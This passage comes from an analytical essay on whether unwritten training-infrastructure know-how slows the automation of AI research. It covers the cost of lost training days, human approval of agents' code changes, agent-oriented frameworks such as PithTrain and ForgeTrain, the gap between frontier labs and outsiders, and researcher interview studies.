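The limits set by compute and expertise overlap, though, because better infrastructure gets more training out of the same chips. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training software written by agents used chips 4.7% to 33.2% more efficiently than established software. At those rates, a run that takes 100 days on established software would take about 75 to 95.5 days. A lab whose agents could not make such improvements would lose some effective compute as well as engineers' time.

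### What a lost day costs

At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a mistake that loses one day on 16,384 chips costs 16,384 × 24 × $2, or about $786,000. On 100,000 chips, it costs $4.8 million.

At these prices, a lab may want a person to approve an agent's changes even if the agent is very good. If we assume that a review takes an engineer half an hour, costs $100 and catches half of the changes that would lose a day, it pays for itself when more than about one change in 3,900 would lose a day. An agent could be more careful than most engineers and still make such changes more often than that.

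Approval is worth much less when the run has already stopped. Half an hour of idle time on 16,384 chips costs about $16,400, so waiting for the same review makes sense only if more than about one repair in 24 would lose a day. This may be why Meta automated most restarts of its Llama 3 run. These estimates support letting software or agents handle urgent repairs while people approve optional changes, such as a new communication library or a different layout.

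The most expensive mistakes are those that nobody notices. If a bad change crashes the job immediately, the lab restarts from the last checkpoint and loses perhaps 20 minutes, or about $11,000. The bug in SmolLM3's random seeds went unnoticed for two days on 384 chips, which would cost about $37,000 at the same price, and two days on 16,384 chips would cost $1.6 million. The reviewer's expertise matters here because an engineer who doesn't recognise the early signs of a problem will approve the same change the agent would have made.

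Software teams elsewhere can work under looser rules. Lopopolo's team merged changes with few compulsory checks, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Agents did nearly all the reviewing, and human review was optional. He says having so few checks would be irresponsible in a team that produced changes more slowly. It would also be risky for a training run, where corrections can cost more than the engineer's salary.

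A lab could have agents write and debug nearly all of the code while people still approve the consequential steps. OpenAI reports that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. An approval that takes half an hour adds little time to a project of several months, as long as the approver is available when the agents need an answer.

### Changing the work to suit agents

Labs can also shrink the barrier by changing the infrastructure so that running it takes less undocumented expertise, for example by simplifying the code. *PithTrain* (2026) presents a training framework designed for coding agents, with about 11,000 lines of code compared with 149,000 in Megatron-LM. Assuming 10 tokens a line, PithTrain is about 110,000 tokens long and Megatron-LM is about 1.5 million, more than most models can take in at once.

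PithTrain's developers also removed indirection, where a setting in another file determines which function the code calls at run time. Indirection lets a framework reuse code across many models, but an agent has to trace the setting to know what will run. In Megatron-LM, for example, agents added a command-line option by hand and the program crashed because another part of the framework had already created the same option automatically.

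The researchers gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, 20 tasks on three frameworks, ranging from answering questions about the code to adding a newly published model design. On the four tasks that added a new feature, the agent needed up to 62% fewer steps and up to 44% less chip time with PithTrain than with Megatron-LM.

However, the agent completed every task on all three frameworks, although complicated code made the work slower and more expensive. This is evidence against a strong barrier, at least for public frameworks that the agent may have seen in training. The tasks ran on a single server with eight chips, so they did not test whether the agent could handle faults that appear at scale.

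Better records also helped. PithTrain includes written procedures for recurring jobs, such as checking that a change hasn't affected the model's error, or launching a run on several servers. Each procedure lists what must be in place before the agent starts, and the checking procedure ends with a script that reports pass or fail. When the researchers deleted the checking procedure, the agent needed 114 steps instead of 34, but it still reached the right verdict every time.

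Records also need upkeep, so Meta runs automated jobs every few weeks to repair outdated references in the context files that agents wrote for its data pipeline. Meta says that getting guidance on complex procedures now takes about 30 minutes, down from about two days of research and consulting engineers. Lopopolo's team went further and tried to put everything the agents might need into the code repository, including design decisions made in chat, because agents can't use information they can't see.

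This suited a new product. The team started with an empty repository in August 2025 and had about a million lines of agent-written code five months later. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long. Progress was slow at first because the engineers had not yet given the agents enough tools and structure. A lab with ten years of training code would have to write down many old decisions whose reasons nobody remembers.

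*ForgeTrain*, from Tsinghua University, the company ModelBest and other institutions, offers a way around that problem. Agents build a new training framework from nothing and use a trusted older one as the standard of correctness:

1. The agent runs the old framework once and saves the results of its calculations. It also writes the tests that the new framework will have to pass, which it then can't change.
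2. It builds the new framework in small steps. At this stage every saved result must match exactly, down to the last bit.
3. It then looks for faster ways to do the same work. The calculations may now differ slightly, but the model must train equally well.
4. The system keeps a change if a real training run passes the test, and otherwise undoes it.

The agent doesn't have to know why the old framework does something, because any departure from it shows up as a mismatch. A lab could use its private framework as the standard and transfer many undocumented decisions without anybody explaining them. The method still draws on people's knowledge, since engineers had to make the old framework trustworthy, and He and colleagues gave the agents a written collection of past experience with speeding up training code. The method would also copy the old framework's flaws, so if that framework had contained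 SmolLM3's seed bug, the new one would have it too.

He and colleagues built frameworks for seven combinations of model and hardware. They checked three in long training runs, with models of up to about a billion parameters, so the method remains untested anywhere near frontier scale. A faster framework also does little to help an engineer judge whether a run looks healthy.

The remaining change is to give agents a place to test changes where failures cost little. Lopopolo's team let agents start a separate copy of the product for each change, with its own logs and measurements, and delete it afterwards. The equivalent for training would be a small test cluster. At $2 per chip-hour, 64 chips cost about $1.1 million a year, which is less than the 16,384-chip run costs in a day and a half. A test cluster would therefore pay for itself by preventing two lost days a year, though it would still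 miss faults that appear only at scale.

None of these projects concerns the software behind a frontier lab's largest runs. Labs have good reasons to make similar changes there and may have done so without publishing them, but rewriting a framework while a production run depends on it is risky.

### Insiders and outsiders

The same expertise can be a much weaker barrier for a lab than for everyone else. Suppose a lab and an outside company use the same model as their coding agent. The lab's agent can search years of incident reports, configurations and logs from very large runs. The outside company's agent has Megatron-LM, the public playbooks and whatever the company has recorded on its own cluster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists AI companies' unmatched data on their own workflows, and their expertise in them, as one reason to expect AI research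 to be automated before most other work.

If agents work five times as fast as people, and this advantage let the lab's agents do 95% of the work and the outsider's only 80%, the lab would move 1.5 times as fast as the outsider (a speedup of 4.2 against 2.8). Including the four weeks of waiting reduces the ratio to about 1.1. But the lab probably also has more chips, so the outsider may wait longer for its experiments.

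The outsider can start with compact code written for agents, whereas the lab has to work around its old systems. *MOLT* (2026), for example, is an open framework for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Each mechanism is a single file of a few hundred lines that a researcher can hand to a coding agent. The outsider also doesn't need the lab's expertise about its own cluster, but the outsider's agents will have to find the faults in a different one, with fewer large runs to learn from.

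Outsiders may also lose access to the best agents. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report that 17 of the 25 researchers they interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In a more careful count of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, only half expected the models to stay internal, a fifth expected public release and the rest said it would depend. The most common reason for keeping a model internal, given in 12 interviews, was to avoid helping competitors.

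The labs with the most private expertise matter most to how fast AI systems will help build their successors, because they are also building the strongest models. Undocumented expertise could therefore slow the spread of automated AI development while doing little to slow the leading labs. Three of the interviewees doubted that labs could keep such a lead for long, citing leaks, espionage, staff changing jobs and the chance that others would make the same discoveries.

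### What AI researchers say about the barrier

The older interviews deal with infrastructure more directly. For Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers, four of whom had worked on large language models at frontier labs or on leading open models. One said that much of their work, such as dealing with problems in large computing clusters, would not appear in a typical research paper. Another had to work out how chips were designed in order to write faster code for them.

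Owen concluded that models' training data lacks many details of organising distributed training, but that it was unclear whether this was a major obstacle. He put monitoring training runs among the tasks that would be easier to automate, which fits the relatively high success rate OpenAI reported for monitoring two years later. One participant had already replied to premise 3 of the barrier argument, pointing out that an agent without relevant examples in its training could instead get the documentation a human researcher would get.

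Field and colleagues conducted their interviews in August and September 2025. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry and nonprofits. The sample was not random, because ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. The first author identified the themes alone, and the AI model Claude sorted the participants' positions into categories.

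When asked what might limit the automation of AI research, participants named compute in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One frontier-lab researcher thought a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". The reported constraints do not include private infrastructure or unwritten know-how.

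This is weak evidence that researchers consider the barrier unimportant. The interviewers asked about constraints in general, so participants might not have thought of infrastructure. The study also lists all 11 current and former frontier-company staff as research scientists. An infrastructure engineer on call for stalled runs might have answered differently.

Few named people on either side have written specifically about infrastructure know-how. Lee's argument is about learning on the job in general, and the interviewees are anonymous. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) come closest to supporting the barrier in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Citing Marin's experience, they write that monitoring large training runs can be particularly tricky because it involves rules of thumb and interventions made on the spot. They note that data on how well AI can help remains limited, but they don't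 predict that automation will stall there. On the other side, He and colleagues argue that agents building a training framework mainly lack a plan, since they can already write many of the fast components. Their claim is about writing the software and doesn't address who should monitor the run.
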